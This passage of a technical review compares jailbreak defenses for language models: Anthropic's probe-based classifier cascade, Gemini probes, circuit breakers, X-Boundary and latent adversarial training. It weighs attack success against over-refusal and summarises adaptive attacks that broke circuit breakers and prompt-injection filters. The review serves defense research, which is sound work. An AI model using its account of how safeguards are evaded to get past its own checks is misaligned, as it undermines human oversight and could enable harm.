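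Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attacks correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, and took less computation. They chose the weights for this comparison using the same attacks they tested on, but this probably made little difference, since equal weights did almost as well.

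McKenzie and colleagues report a similar result for a different task. Combining a probe with a language-model monitor worked better than the probe alone, even when the monitor was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different errors. Anthropic also claims that internal activations are harder for attackers to manipulate than the final output. A test on saved attacks cannot establish this, because those attacks did not target the probe.

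On live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. If the system had refused every exchange the probe flagged, the refusal rate would have been roughly 110 times as high.

### The four systems side by side

The table gives the published results for all four systems. It shows computation relative to the 2025-style system, which Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for the comparison.

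| System | Guarded model | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval (not in the paper) | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
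| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The computation figures are the most reliable, because the differences are far too large for changes in the testing to explain. The final system needs 3.5% as much computation as the 2025 type and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier.

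### How far refusals fell

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table, refusals fall from 0.073% with the older type of system to 0.050% with the final one, a drop of about 32%, or 2.3 fewer refusals per 10,000 queries. The final system refuses more than the two intermediate ones, so adding the probe seems to have slightly raised refusals while saving a great deal of computation.

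The advertised comparison mixes two measurements. The 0.38 figure was an increase over an unguarded model, counted in conversations, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% figure is the share of queries in Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic flagged by a system that covers all four kinds of weapon.

Most of the advertised drop in refusals is between the original 2025 system and a rebuilt version with the same basic design. The rebuilt version refused only 0.073% of traffic, although its forbidden list was broader. This may be partly because the researchers limited its false alarms to 0.1% of WildChat, whereas the 2025 thresholds could add refusals to as many as 0.5% of multi-turn WildChat conversations. If so, the original system could also have had a much lower refusal rate, with some loss of robustness.

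Rates per query and rates per conversation are also not directly comparable. If each conversation contained five queries and flags fell at random, flagging 0.05% of queries would affect about 0.25% of conversations. Flags probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the real figure lower.

Cunningham and colleagues obtained the 0.05% figure from a shadow deployment, in which a system runs on live traffic without affecting what users receive. It ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. But in an appendix, they say the production figures for all four systems came from the first week after deployment. The systems ran at different times and guarded different models, so some of the variation between 0.036% and 0.073% may reflect differences in what people asked.

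The 0.05% flag rate on live traffic also includes any flagged exchanges that really were harmful, although Anthropic describes it as refusals "on harmless queries". Attacks are rare, so most flags may well be false alarms, but at such a low rate even a few real attacks could make up a noticeable share of them. In this respect, the published figure probably overstates how often ordinary users are wrongly refused.

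However, the 0.05% rate leaves out harmless requests that the chat model itself refuses, and it averages over all users. Suppose, for illustration, that one query in 200 concerned advanced biology or chemistry, and that all the flagged queries were among these. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean that the system blocked one in ten of them. The paper reports no refusal rate for the final system on scientific questions, although the system's probe is known to flag such questions more often and supplies more than half of the final score.

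### How far robustness improved

The final system's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is about a quarter of the older type's, but the final system's figure is based on a single successful attack. The intervals in the table treat each count as Poisson, the standard model for rare events that occur independently at a steady rate. On that assumption, the older type's true rate could plausibly be from 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand queries, and the final system's from 0.0001 to 0.028.

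Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so we compared the counts directly. If both systems had the same true rate, a split at least this favorable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger if we combine the three newer systems, all of which judge the whole exchange. Together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate, and chance alone would produce so large a difference in their favor only about 4% or 5% of the time. Judging whole exchanges therefore probably helped. We can't conclude from these counts that the final system is more robust than the exchange classifier or the cascade.

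Even these calculations may understate the uncertainty, because successes aren't independent when participants share ideas or one participant submits several versions of the same attack. Queries are also an imperfect measure of effort. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made nearly two attempts a minute, which suggests that they automated some of the attempts. A program with more automation could have fewer successes per query even if its attackers succeeded as often per hour.

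Anthropic changed the test along with the system. The classifiers guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions with their grading criteria for practice. They raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers, and reduced the rewards for attacks that worked on only some of the questions. The practice material and the higher top reward should have made the later tests harder for the systems to withstand. The lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that worked on six or seven questions, which would still have counted as high-risk. It isn't clear whether the changes favor the later systems overall.

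The time needed to find an attack is even weaker evidence. The only successful attack on the final system took 30 hours, longer than it took to find the first high-risk vulnerability in any other system, according to the paper. But the fastest of 13 successful attacks will usually be faster than the only success in another test, even if both systems are equally hard to break. Successful attacks on the cascade took 33 hours on average, slightly longer than the one success against the final system.

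Anthropic also says that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that works on all eight questions. Under the usual definition, which the paper also gives, a universal jailbreak only has to work on most of the questions, and the one successful attack worked on at least six. Testing was also brief compared with the program that found four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the older type. At that program's rate, 198,000 queries would yield about 1.1 such attacks, with roughly a one in three chance of finding none.

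No participant in the cascade's bounty program found a single attack that got all the questions answered in as much detail as an unrestricted model would give. According to a footnote, however, expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Those jailbreaks might not work on the final system, which has a different first stage and scoring rule, but they show that experts may succeed even when a bounty program finds no such attack.

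### A similar design at Google

Google DeepMind uses probes in production with its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives error rates on both harmful and harmless prompts, including harmless prompts that look harmful, for which Anthropic's paper gives no figures. The probes classify only the user's input.

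The table compares a simple linear probe with the probe the researchers selected for further tests and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier. The look-alikes are harmless security requests, such as questions about how a past breach happened. In the story-based attacks, a second model hid each harmful request inside a narrative.

| Prompts | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
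|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless look-alikes wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Plain attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Story-based attacks missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely raises the average when the prompt also contains hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. Anthropic's probe also smooths its scores over a short stretch, which should prevent the same problem.

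The selected probe wrongly flagged look-alikes at about ten times the rate it flagged ordinary coding requests. This was partly deliberate, because Kramár and colleagues consider occasional refusals of look-alikes acceptable. When they set the thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a look-alike. An operator with many security professionals among its users might choose different weights.

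In Google's cascade, the probe classifies the prompts that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and only the uncertain ones go to Gemini. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system had a lower weighted error than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. The researchers warn that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

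## Is the gain more than a greater readiness to refuse?

A model could do well on ordinary conversations and still have learned to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. The post *Breaking Circuit Breakers* tested for this by giving harmless OR-Bench prompts to the developers' release of the rerouted Llama-3-8B. The rerouted model refused 38.5% of them, compared with 4% for the original Llama-3.

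One of the post's authors, tbenthompson on LessWrong, argued that such a change makes the gain in robustness less impressive, because the easiest way to make attacks fail is to move the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests.

The bell-curve formula shows how serious this objection could be. In the developers' own tests, attacks succeeded an average of 38.1% of the time against the original Llama-3 and 3.8% against the rerouted model. If the model had only become stricter, refusing 38.5% of the OR-Bench prompts instead of 4%, the formula predicts that attack success would have dropped to 3.9%. With the developers' WildChat refusal rates (2.2% before and 6.2% after), it predicts 22%. Rerouting therefore looks no better than extra strictness when refusals are measured on OR-Bench, but far better when they are measured on WildChat. The formula is crude, especially for attacks that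 tamper with the model's reply or activations, but the choice of harmless prompts clearly affects the comparison a great deal.

The post also reports two successful attacks by people with access to the model's weights. One changed only the target wording and succeeded with the fourth wording tried. A commenter objected that the attackers had chosen and tested that wording on the same single example. tbenthompson still called the original paper "actually a major step forward in adversarial defense".

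### Ordinary requests or difficult ones?

Another commenter asked why the rerouted Llama-3 refused far less often than Claude 3 Opus on WildChat but not on OR-Bench. tbenthompson then tested five models on both datasets, using 200 non-toxic English requests from WildChat.

| Model | WildChat refusals | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B with rerouting | 9% | 38.5% |
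| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |

The WildChat results broadly confirm the developers' figures. Rerouting raised the refusal rate by 3.5 percentage points here and by 4 in the original paper, though an increase of 7 refusals in 200 could, on its own, easily be due to chance.

tbenthompson also read the WildChat requests that at least one model had refused. Many of the refusals had nothing to do with danger. The Claude models declined to write fiction about copyrighted characters, for example, and the automated grader counted some requests for clarification as refusals. The favorable comparison with Claude 3 Opus in the circuit-breaker paper therefore reveals little about how well either model recognizes harm.

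The refusals that rerouting added were different. When a user asked for websites with free e-books, Llama-3 suggested Project Gutenberg, but the rerouted model refused. If all the added WildChat refusals were for requests as suspicious as OR-Bench's, about one in nine or ten WildChat requests would have to be that suspicious. That seems high, so the rerouted model probably refuses some ordinary requests too.

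OR-Bench is a better test of the sceptics' objection than WildChat. The objection is about whether a defense has improved a model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, and WildChat contains too few borderline requests to show this. OR-Bench can show it because its prompts are designed to provoke refusals, though it can't show how often such requests occur. Something like WildChat is more useful for a company that wants to know how many of its users will meet an unnecessary refusal, because it contains what people actually type. One commenter doubted that refusing suspicious requests was a flaw at all.

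tbenthompson suspected that the rerouted model was reacting to particular words. It refused to help someone with Covid get treatment when the request ended with "without breaking the law". Another commenter replied that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because the model correctly refused a harmful request that used only a euphemism, as well as harmful requests in French.

### What would count as a better tradeoff

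The simplest evidence that a defense does more than make a model stricter is that the model answers fewer harmful requests and also refuses fewer harmless ones. If refusals of harmless requests rise, researchers can compare two defenses at the same refusal rate, or vary each defense's settings and plot its whole trade-off curve. For a fine-tuned model, those settings include the strength of the penalty for altering harmless answers, the number of training steps and the mix of examples.

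For the sceptics' question, the harmless prompts should be difficult and absent from training, and the count of refusals should include garbled replies.

Ideally, the comparison would also include the original model made stricter by simple means, such as Joad and colleagues' method of adding a vector to the activations. A researcher could make the undefended Llama-3 stricter in this way until it refused 38.5% of OR-Bench prompts, and then attack it. If the attacks failed as often as they do against the rerouted model, the sceptics would be right that the rerouted model's gain is only a greater readiness to refuse.

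*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* makes nearly this comparison for latent adversarial training. It includes DRO, which automatically optimizes a safety prompt without changing the model's weights. With DRO, Llama-3-8B refused 37.7% of 130 OR-Bench prompts, and attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time on average across six tests. With untargeted latent adversarial training, the model refused 37.2% of the prompts, but attacks succeeded 21.6% of the time on average, mainly because one adaptive attack still worked on 85.5% of requests.

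The targeted version did better, with 5.1% of attacks succeeding and 44.6% of the harmless prompts refused. The formula predicts that if DRO were strict enough to refuse that many, about 7% of attacks would succeed. On a second set of harmful requests, average attack success was almost the same, at 16.8% for targeted training and 17.3% for DRO. Latent adversarial training therefore looks at best slightly better than a good safety prompt at resisting attacks. But targeted training barely changed the model's score on a factual quiz, while DRO lowered it from 52.4 to 40.6. With only 130 harmless prompts, each refusal rate could be off by about 8 percentage points.

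### Independent measurements

Several groups have measured attack success and refusals for the same defended models. None of them developed circuit breakers, but most were proposing a competing method.

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested defenses against multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread an attack over several messages. They retrained the rerouting models on additional multi-turn examples, so these differ from the versions the original developers released. They measured refusals on XSTest and OKTest, whose prompts were written by people, and on OR-Bench and PHTest, whose prompts were generated by language models.

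In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained several defenses on the same dataset and ran each experiment three times. They used six tests that need only a prompt and three that use the model's weights. Their harmless prompts came from PHTest, from the hard subset of OR-Bench, and from FalseReject, Amazon's set of sensitive but safe requests.

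Wang and colleagues put separate guards around Llama-3-8B and ran nine attacks. Each cell in the table gives the average attack success rate, then the average refusal rate on harmless prompts, both in percent.

| Tested by | Harmless prompts | Model | Undefended | Rerouting | X-Boundary | Another defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench, PHTest | Llama-3-8B | 39.2 / 9.4 | 9.0 / 34.8 | 9.2 / 14.8 | Refusal training: 9.3 / 37.2 |
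| Lu and colleagues | The same | Mistral-7B | 53.2 / 12.1 | 12.8 / 45.6 | 14.5 / 19.8 | Refusal training: 25.8 / 45.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | The same | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2 / 8.2 | 11.0 / 31.1 | 13.7 / 11.9 | Refusal training: 15.0 / 46.7 |
| Lu and colleagues | The same | Qwen2.5-14B | 57.0 / 4.8 | 12.0 / 47.8 | 14.0 / 7.8 | Refusal training: 26.0 / 47.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PHTest, OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject | Llama-3-8B | 13.7 / 40.3 | 7.5 / 45.2 | 11.3 / 41.8 | RepBend: 5.5 / 76.0 |
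| Zhang and colleagues | The same | Mistral-7B | 46.1 / 13.5 | 9.3 / 37.5 | 11.0 / 27.4 | RepBend: 4.0 / 81.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 / 15.1 | 16.9 / 15.6 | 17.1 / 15.0 | RepBend: 7.9 / 64.9 |
| *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* | OR-Bench | Llama-3-8B | 31.8 / 10.0 | not given / 13.3 | not tested | Targeted latent adversarial training: 5.1 / 44.6 |
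| Wang and colleagues | OR-Bench | Llama-3-8B | 23.7 / not given | not tested | not tested | SelfDefend (checks the prompt): 16.0 / 22.1 |

In six of the seven two-sided tests of rerouting, refusals rose by 5 to 43 points. In the seventh, on Qwen2.5-7B, rerouting hardly changed refusals, but it also did little to reduce successful attacks. Lu and colleagues argue that very high refusal rates make attack success rates unreliable, because a defense may be rejecting requests indiscriminately.

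Their own results suggest that rerouting does more than ordinary refusal training applied harder, at least on three of the four models. On Mistral and Qwen2.5-14B, the two methods produced nearly the same average refusal rate, but attacks succeeded only about half as often against rerouting. On Qwen2.5-7B, rerouting did better on both measures, and on Llama-3 the two were almost equal. The match in refusal rates is only approximate, since the averages hide differences between test sets. On Mistral, rerouting refused more OR-Bench prompts than refusal training did, but fewer prompts on each of the other three sets.

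The next table compares the measured attack success rates with those the formula predicts for an undefended model that reached the same refusal rate only by becoming stricter.

| Test | Rerouting, measured | Strictness alone | X-Boundary, measured | Strictness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 9.0% | 11% | 9.2% | 29% |
| Lu and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 12.8% | 16% | 14.5% | 40% |
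| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.0% | 25% | 13.7% | 51% |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 12.0% | 8% | 14.0% | 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 7.5% | 11% | 11.3% | 13% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 9.3% | 19% | 11.0% | 27% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9% | 18% | 17.1% | 18% |

By this estimate, rerouting usually does somewhat better than extra strictness, but only twice by a wide margin, and on Qwen2.5-14B it does worse. The estimate may overstate the benefit of extra strictness. A developer would probably use refusal training to make a model stricter, and on Mistral and Qwen2.5-14B that training let through far more attacks than the formula predicts.

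The 38.5% figure also doesn't hold for every rerouted Llama-3. When Lu and colleagues trained one without the multi-turn examples, it refused 14.3% of OR-Bench prompts, compared with 8.0% for the undefended model. Attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time, while about 26% would be expected from strictness alone. Adding the multi-turn examples cut attack success to 9.0% but raised the average refusal rate from 17.1% to 34.8%.

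The 13.3% in the table calls for more caution because the graders for that test sorted replies into direct refusals, indirect refusals and direct answers, with no category for nonsense. The paper omits rerouting's attack results because the model so often gave repetitive or meaningless replies to jailbreaks. If it also gave them to harmless prompts, its true rate of unhelpful replies could be much higher. This is a serious possibility, since Wertheizer and colleagues found that one rerouted Llama-3 garbled 77% of its replies to OR-Bench.

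RepBend, the variant from Yousefpour and colleagues, shows that attack success can be misleading by itself. Its developers reported the lowest attack success in most tests that use a model's internals. Zhang and colleagues also found very low rates, but the versions they retrained refused between 65% and 81% of difficult harmless prompts. At those refusal rates, the formula predicts that strictness alone would reduce attack success to 1% or 2%, which is lower than Zhang and colleagues measured. RepBend's developers might have obtained a better balance with their own settings.

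Zhang and colleagues rank defenses by a weighted average of attack success and over-refusal, where lower is better. With equal weights, rerouting on Mistral scores 23.4 and RepBend 42.5. For high-risk uses, they recommend giving attack success a weight of 0.7 to 0.9. At 0.9, RepBend scores 11.7 and rerouting 12.1, so the order reverses. Such a score can help an operator choose between defenses, but it can't show whether either one is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

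Other comparisons also link low attack success to refusing too much. *ASGuard* (2025) found that circuit breakers stopped every attempt in its main attack test on Llama 3.1, but another score fell sharply to 30.6, which it attributed to excessive refusals. Its own defense scored 71.8 while cutting attack success by 34 points. *DoubtProbe* (2026) found that LlamaGuard2 and SmoothLLM, which are outside this family of defenses, achieved very low attack success by blocking many harmless requests.

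### Separating harmful requests from those that resemble them

A defense might avoid most of the added refusals if it could separate harmful requests from borderline-harmless ones inside the model. Zhang and colleagues examined why this is difficult by training small classifiers to distinguish 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary ones using a model's activations. The classifiers did this accurately, but they classified harmless OR-Bench prompts much as they did malicious ones. Training that disrupts representations of harmful text is therefore likely to disrupt representations of these harmless prompts as well.

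This does not prove that the model lacks the information to separate them. A classifier trained only on malicious and plainly ordinary prompts could succeed by detecting a dangerous subject, and would then misclassify a harmless question about that subject. It might do better with borderline examples in its training set. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* offers some support for this. In its visualizations, borderline prompts started close to harmless ones and shifted toward harmful ones only after adversarial training.

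X-Boundary trains a model to make the distinction. Lu and colleagues took up to 500 borderline-harmless prompts from OR-Bench's larger collection, had GPT-4o write helpful answers, and added them to the retain set. They also added a separation loss. If r is the trained model's representation of a refusal and b its representation of a borderline prompt with a helpful answer,

separation loss = max(0, cos(r, b)).

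The loss is zero once the representation of a borderline prompt is perpendicular to that of a refusal. The loss uses refusals because the rest of the training tends to move harmful representations toward them. Keeping borderline prompts away from refusals should therefore also keep them away from the rerouted harmful content.

On Llama-3, the additional examples reduced average refusals from 34.8% to 19.8%, and the separation loss reduced them further to 14.8%, compared with 9.4% for the undefended model. Attack success stayed close to 9% throughout, so most of the improvement came from better training data. On Qwen2.5-7B, the additional examples greatly reduced refusals on OR-Bench, but refusals on the handwritten prompts in OKTest rose from 26.0% to 28.3%. The separation loss then cut OKTest refusals to 16.7%.

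OR-Bench is an easier test for X-Boundary because the method's training examples came from the same source, although the researchers removed overlapping prompts. On the other three sets, X-Boundary recovered 70% to 93% of the compliance that rerouting had lost, depending on the model. The average attack success rate was 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points higher than with rerouting. A change in strictness could not plausibly reduce refusals so much while increasing successful attacks so little.

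X-Boundary also worked better than rerouting on models trained for long reasoning. On a version of Llama-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, rerouting only reduced compliance with plain harmful requests from 55.4% to 52.8%. X-Boundary reduced it to 13.3%, but refusals on PHTest rose from 4.7% to 12.0%.

The retest by Zhang and colleagues is less favorable to X-Boundary, which recovered only about two fifths of the lost compliance on Mistral. On Llama-3, it refused harmless prompts 3.4 percentage points less often than rerouting but let attacks through 3.8 points more often, so it could simply have been less strict. The attacks, training data and harmless prompts all differed from those in the original tests, so it isn't clear which change explains the weaker results.

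Zhang and colleagues' method modifies rerouting in two ways. It gives less weight to harmful training examples whose representations resemble those of borderline-harmless prompts. It also puts the start of a harmful answer before some of the refusals in the retain set, so that the model learns to base its refusals on more than the request alone.

On Llama-3, this lowered attack success from 13.7% to 8.6% and average refusals from 40.3% to 25.4%. Both rates were lower than the undefended model's, so greater strictness cannot be the cause. Some of the fall in refusals may come from training on OR-Bench prompts, but refusals also fell on FalseReject, from 44.4% to 24.8%. Refusals on PHTest rose by one percentage point. On Mistral, average refusals rose from 13.5% to 21.0%, still far below the 37.5% with rerouting.

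Wertheizer and colleagues also tested their method on 500 FalseReject prompts that did not overlap with its training data. Refusals fell on three of the five models, including Mistral (from 18.0% to 10.0%) and Llama-3 (from 39.6% to 35.2%). They barely changed on Qwen-1.5-14B and rose on Vicuna (from 23.6% to 36.4%). The method also stops nearly all attacks developed on other models, so the Mistral result is good evidence of a better tradeoff against those attacks.

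Another approach is to correct over-refusal while the model runs. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* first trains the model adversarially, then shifts the activations of incoming prompts that resemble borderline-harmless ones toward those of ordinary prompts. On Mistral, this shift reduced OR-Bench refusals from 83.1% to 45.0%, but one adaptive attack's success rate rose from 10.7% to 26.4%. By the formula, loosening the model to the same extent without improving it would have raised that rate to about 44%, so the correction probably helps. The paper reports two different refusal rates for its complete method on Llama-3, 26.2% and 36.2%, so the size of the benefit there is uncertain.

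### Comparing whole curves

A few studies vary the strength of a defense and plot the results. Hu and colleagues did this for DAT, their adversarial training method, on Llama-3-8B. They varied the penalty for changing the model's behavior on harmless data and the number of steps in the adversary's search, then measured how often the model complied with harmless XSTest prompts and how often one attack succeeded. DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT at every level of compliance they compared. Even when DAT complied with almost as many harmless prompts as the original model, it was about as robust as the older methods.

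This is good evidence that adversarial training can do more than make a model stricter, but the curves do not include rerouting or targeted latent adversarial training. DAT may also have had an advantage, because the inpainting attack appears similar to the process that generates DAT's training prompts.

Lu and colleagues plotted attack success against refusals of harmless prompts at successive points during training on Llama-3. As training continued, attacks succeeded less often, but the models refused more harmless prompts. X-Boundary had a better combination of the two than the competing methods. This rules out the possibility that those methods did worse only because the researchers stopped training them too late, though it isn't quite the same as comparing the methods at their best settings for each refusal rate.

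*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) plots similar curves for CC-Delta, a method that adjusts a model's activations using features found by a second network. It tests each setting on 16,072 OR-Bench prompts. CC-Delta matched or beat a simpler way of steering activations at most settings, and the other defenses tested had substantially worse tradeoffs. OR-Bench compliance fell more slowly than fluency or the ability to follow instructions, so a test of refusals alone would miss much of the damage from a defense like this one.

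The same paper shows how much the choice of setting matters. On the small model Gemma 2B under the PAIR attack, increasing CC-Delta's safety score from 0.22 to 0.68 lowered its utility score from 0.74 to 0.64. Increasing safety further to 0.99 lowered utility to 0.29. Reporting only the last setting would make the method look extremely safe but almost useless, even though a moderate setting gives much of the protection with far less loss of utility.

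For separate guards, the clearest improvement comes from judging the model's answer together with the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested the same guard, WildGuard, with and without access to the answer. Average attack success was 14.3% when it checked only the prompt and 15.8% when it checked both. They report most false positive rates on a rescaled chart, so the rates given here are approximate and assume that the lowest was close to zero. WildGuard wrongly flagged about 12% of OR-Bench prompts when it checked only the prompt and about 2% when it also checked the answer. For another guard, GuardReasoner, checking the answer too reduced the rate from about 10% to 2%, while attack success rose from 13.5% to 14.1%.

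A harmless question that sounds dangerous usually receives a harmless answer, so seeing the answer should help a guard recognize that the question is harmless. These results support Anthropic's decision to judge whole exchanges, although Wang and colleagues did not test Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's comparisons at equal refusal rates used WildChat, and it has not published a similar comparison on difficult harmless questions about biology or chemistry. Google's cybersecurity test comes closer to such a comparison because it includes harmless requests that look harmful.

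## Does the gain survive attackers who know the defense?

Most comparisons of these defenses use attacks developed against other models. Reported attack success rates against models with circuit breakers range from 2% to 100%, depending on the testers' access to the model, their effort and whether they adapted their attacks to the defense.

### Why a fixed test gives only a lower bound

Suppose testers have a list of six attacks, and each works on 2% of harmful requests. The average attack success rate is 2%. A real attacker can try all six on the same request, though, and if they work on different requests, the attacker gets answers to 12% of them. The attacker can also invent a seventh. For any set of requests, therefore,

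average over the list ≤ share broken by at least one attack on the list ≤ share broken by the best possible attacker.

Developers can measure the first two quantities, but security depends on the third. If 2% of attacks on a fixed list succeed, the best attacker's success rate could be 5% or 100%. The inequality assumes that the grader is correct.

A larger random sample of harmless requests gives a better estimate of the benign refusal rate, because harmless users don't adapt to a defense. Attackers do, and testing more old attacks doesn't reveal new ones. A trade-off curve based on a fixed list of attacks may therefore show refusal rates that are about right and attack success rates that are all too low.

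Nasr and colleagues add that developers often design a defense using known attacks, then test it on similar ones. In their experience, defenses with near-zero reported attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Some developers run attacks that search for a working prompt, but they usually use an unmodified general-purpose search with little computing power.

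Adapting still helps attackers against recent models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on 7,826 harmful requests, with three other models voting on every apparent success. Most successes came from attacks that revised their prompts in response to the model's replies, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. The requests covered ten categories of harm, so the results aren't specific to the subjects that Anthropic's classifiers cover.

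### Failed defenses in image recognition

Researchers learned from work on image classifiers to distrust tests that use a fixed set of attacks. Those attacks create adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences.

A short program can calculate how each pixel affects a classifier's output and use this to change the image so that it fools the classifier. Some defenses only made this calculation unreliable. The standard program then failed, but images that could fool the classifier still existed, and researchers found them by modifying the program. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called the result "a false sense of security" in an influential 2018 paper.

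Detectors fared no better. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) broke four published detectors that nobody had broken before. It fixes each detector's false positive rate, usually at 5% of ordinary images, and counts an attack as a success only if the altered image fools the classifier and gets past the detector. This measures one point on the trade-off curve between catching attacks and flagging harmless inputs under an adaptive attack, which few tests of jailbreak defenses do.

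Adversarial training is one kind of defense that did last. According to Nasr and colleagues, it gave meaningful robustness when developers searched for the worst perturbation at every training step, though only against the kinds of perturbation they trained on. Latent adversarial training, unlike rerouting, works this way, which is some reason to expect more from it. But any guarantee it has covers only small changes to activations, and a prompt can move the activations much further than the training bound allowed.

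Standard automated attacks are an easier test for language models than for image classifiers. Programs find attacks on image classifiers far better than people do, but on language models they are slow, need a lot of computation, and are regularly outperformed by skilled people.

### Stronger automated attacks on circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues reported that attacks on the input embeddings succeeded 15.7% of the time on the rerouted Mistral and 9.6% on the rerouted Llama-3. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) suspected that these rates were too low, because in other fields an attacker who can change a model's internal inputs without limit succeeds every time.

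With the same access and no more compute, better attack settings raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler then collected 20 answers to each request during the attack and counted the request as broken if any answer was harmful. By that measure, they succeeded on every request against both models. Weak attack settings therefore account for about half of the gap between the original figures and 100%, and the extra tries account for the rest. Counting the extra tries seems fair, since somebody who has the weights can generate as many answers as they like.

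They checked 40 of the automated grader's verdicts by hand and found one mistake among 20 successes and three among 20 failures, so the grader probably didn't inflate the result much. Some of the successes may still be stuttering, mostly unusable answers like those Simko and colleagues described.

The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so rerouting didn't make the models weaker. But it gave no lasting protection against attackers with this access. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* had also reported successful attacks by attackers who had the model weights.

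The second re-evaluation is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues published at USENIX Security 2026, a peer-reviewed conference. It reports bypassing 12 defenses, but this is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than it may seem, because only two of the 12 target them. Those two are circuit breakers and RPO, which adds an automatically optimized safety prompt. The other ten defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads on a user's behalf.

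| Defenses | Guard against | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| RPO | Jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor (filters) | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| PIGuard (filter) | Prompt injection | 71% |

The researchers tested circuit breakers with an automated attacker that learned from the defended model's responses. The attacker had the methods section of the circuit-breaker paper and ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each request. Its scoring also used the probability that the defended model gave to harmful text. An ordinary chat user can't see that probability, but the attacker still needed less access than Schwinn and Geisler had. The researchers checked the successes by hand.

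Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defenses that train on existing attacks, and argue that such training doesn't carry over to new ones. This explanation is less convincing than their result, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful content, not on any of the attacks they tested. The failure of circuit breakers suggests that an attacker can get harmful text out of the model through internal states unlike those in the training examples. If so, their central premise, that many attacks lead to the same few harmful states, is only partly true.

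Of the 12 defenses, the four filters are the most similar to constitutional classifiers. Attackers saw the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict after each attempt. In a separate competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, people also got past every filter.

These results are only weak evidence about Anthropic's system. The filters are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, except for Model Armor, whose design is private. They also have a harder task, because a hidden instruction to delete a file may look like an ordinary office note. Nasr and colleagues say the filters couldn't catch such notes without many more false alarms. When someone asks how to make a nerve agent, a useful answer has to contain that information, so a classifier that reads the answer can look for it.

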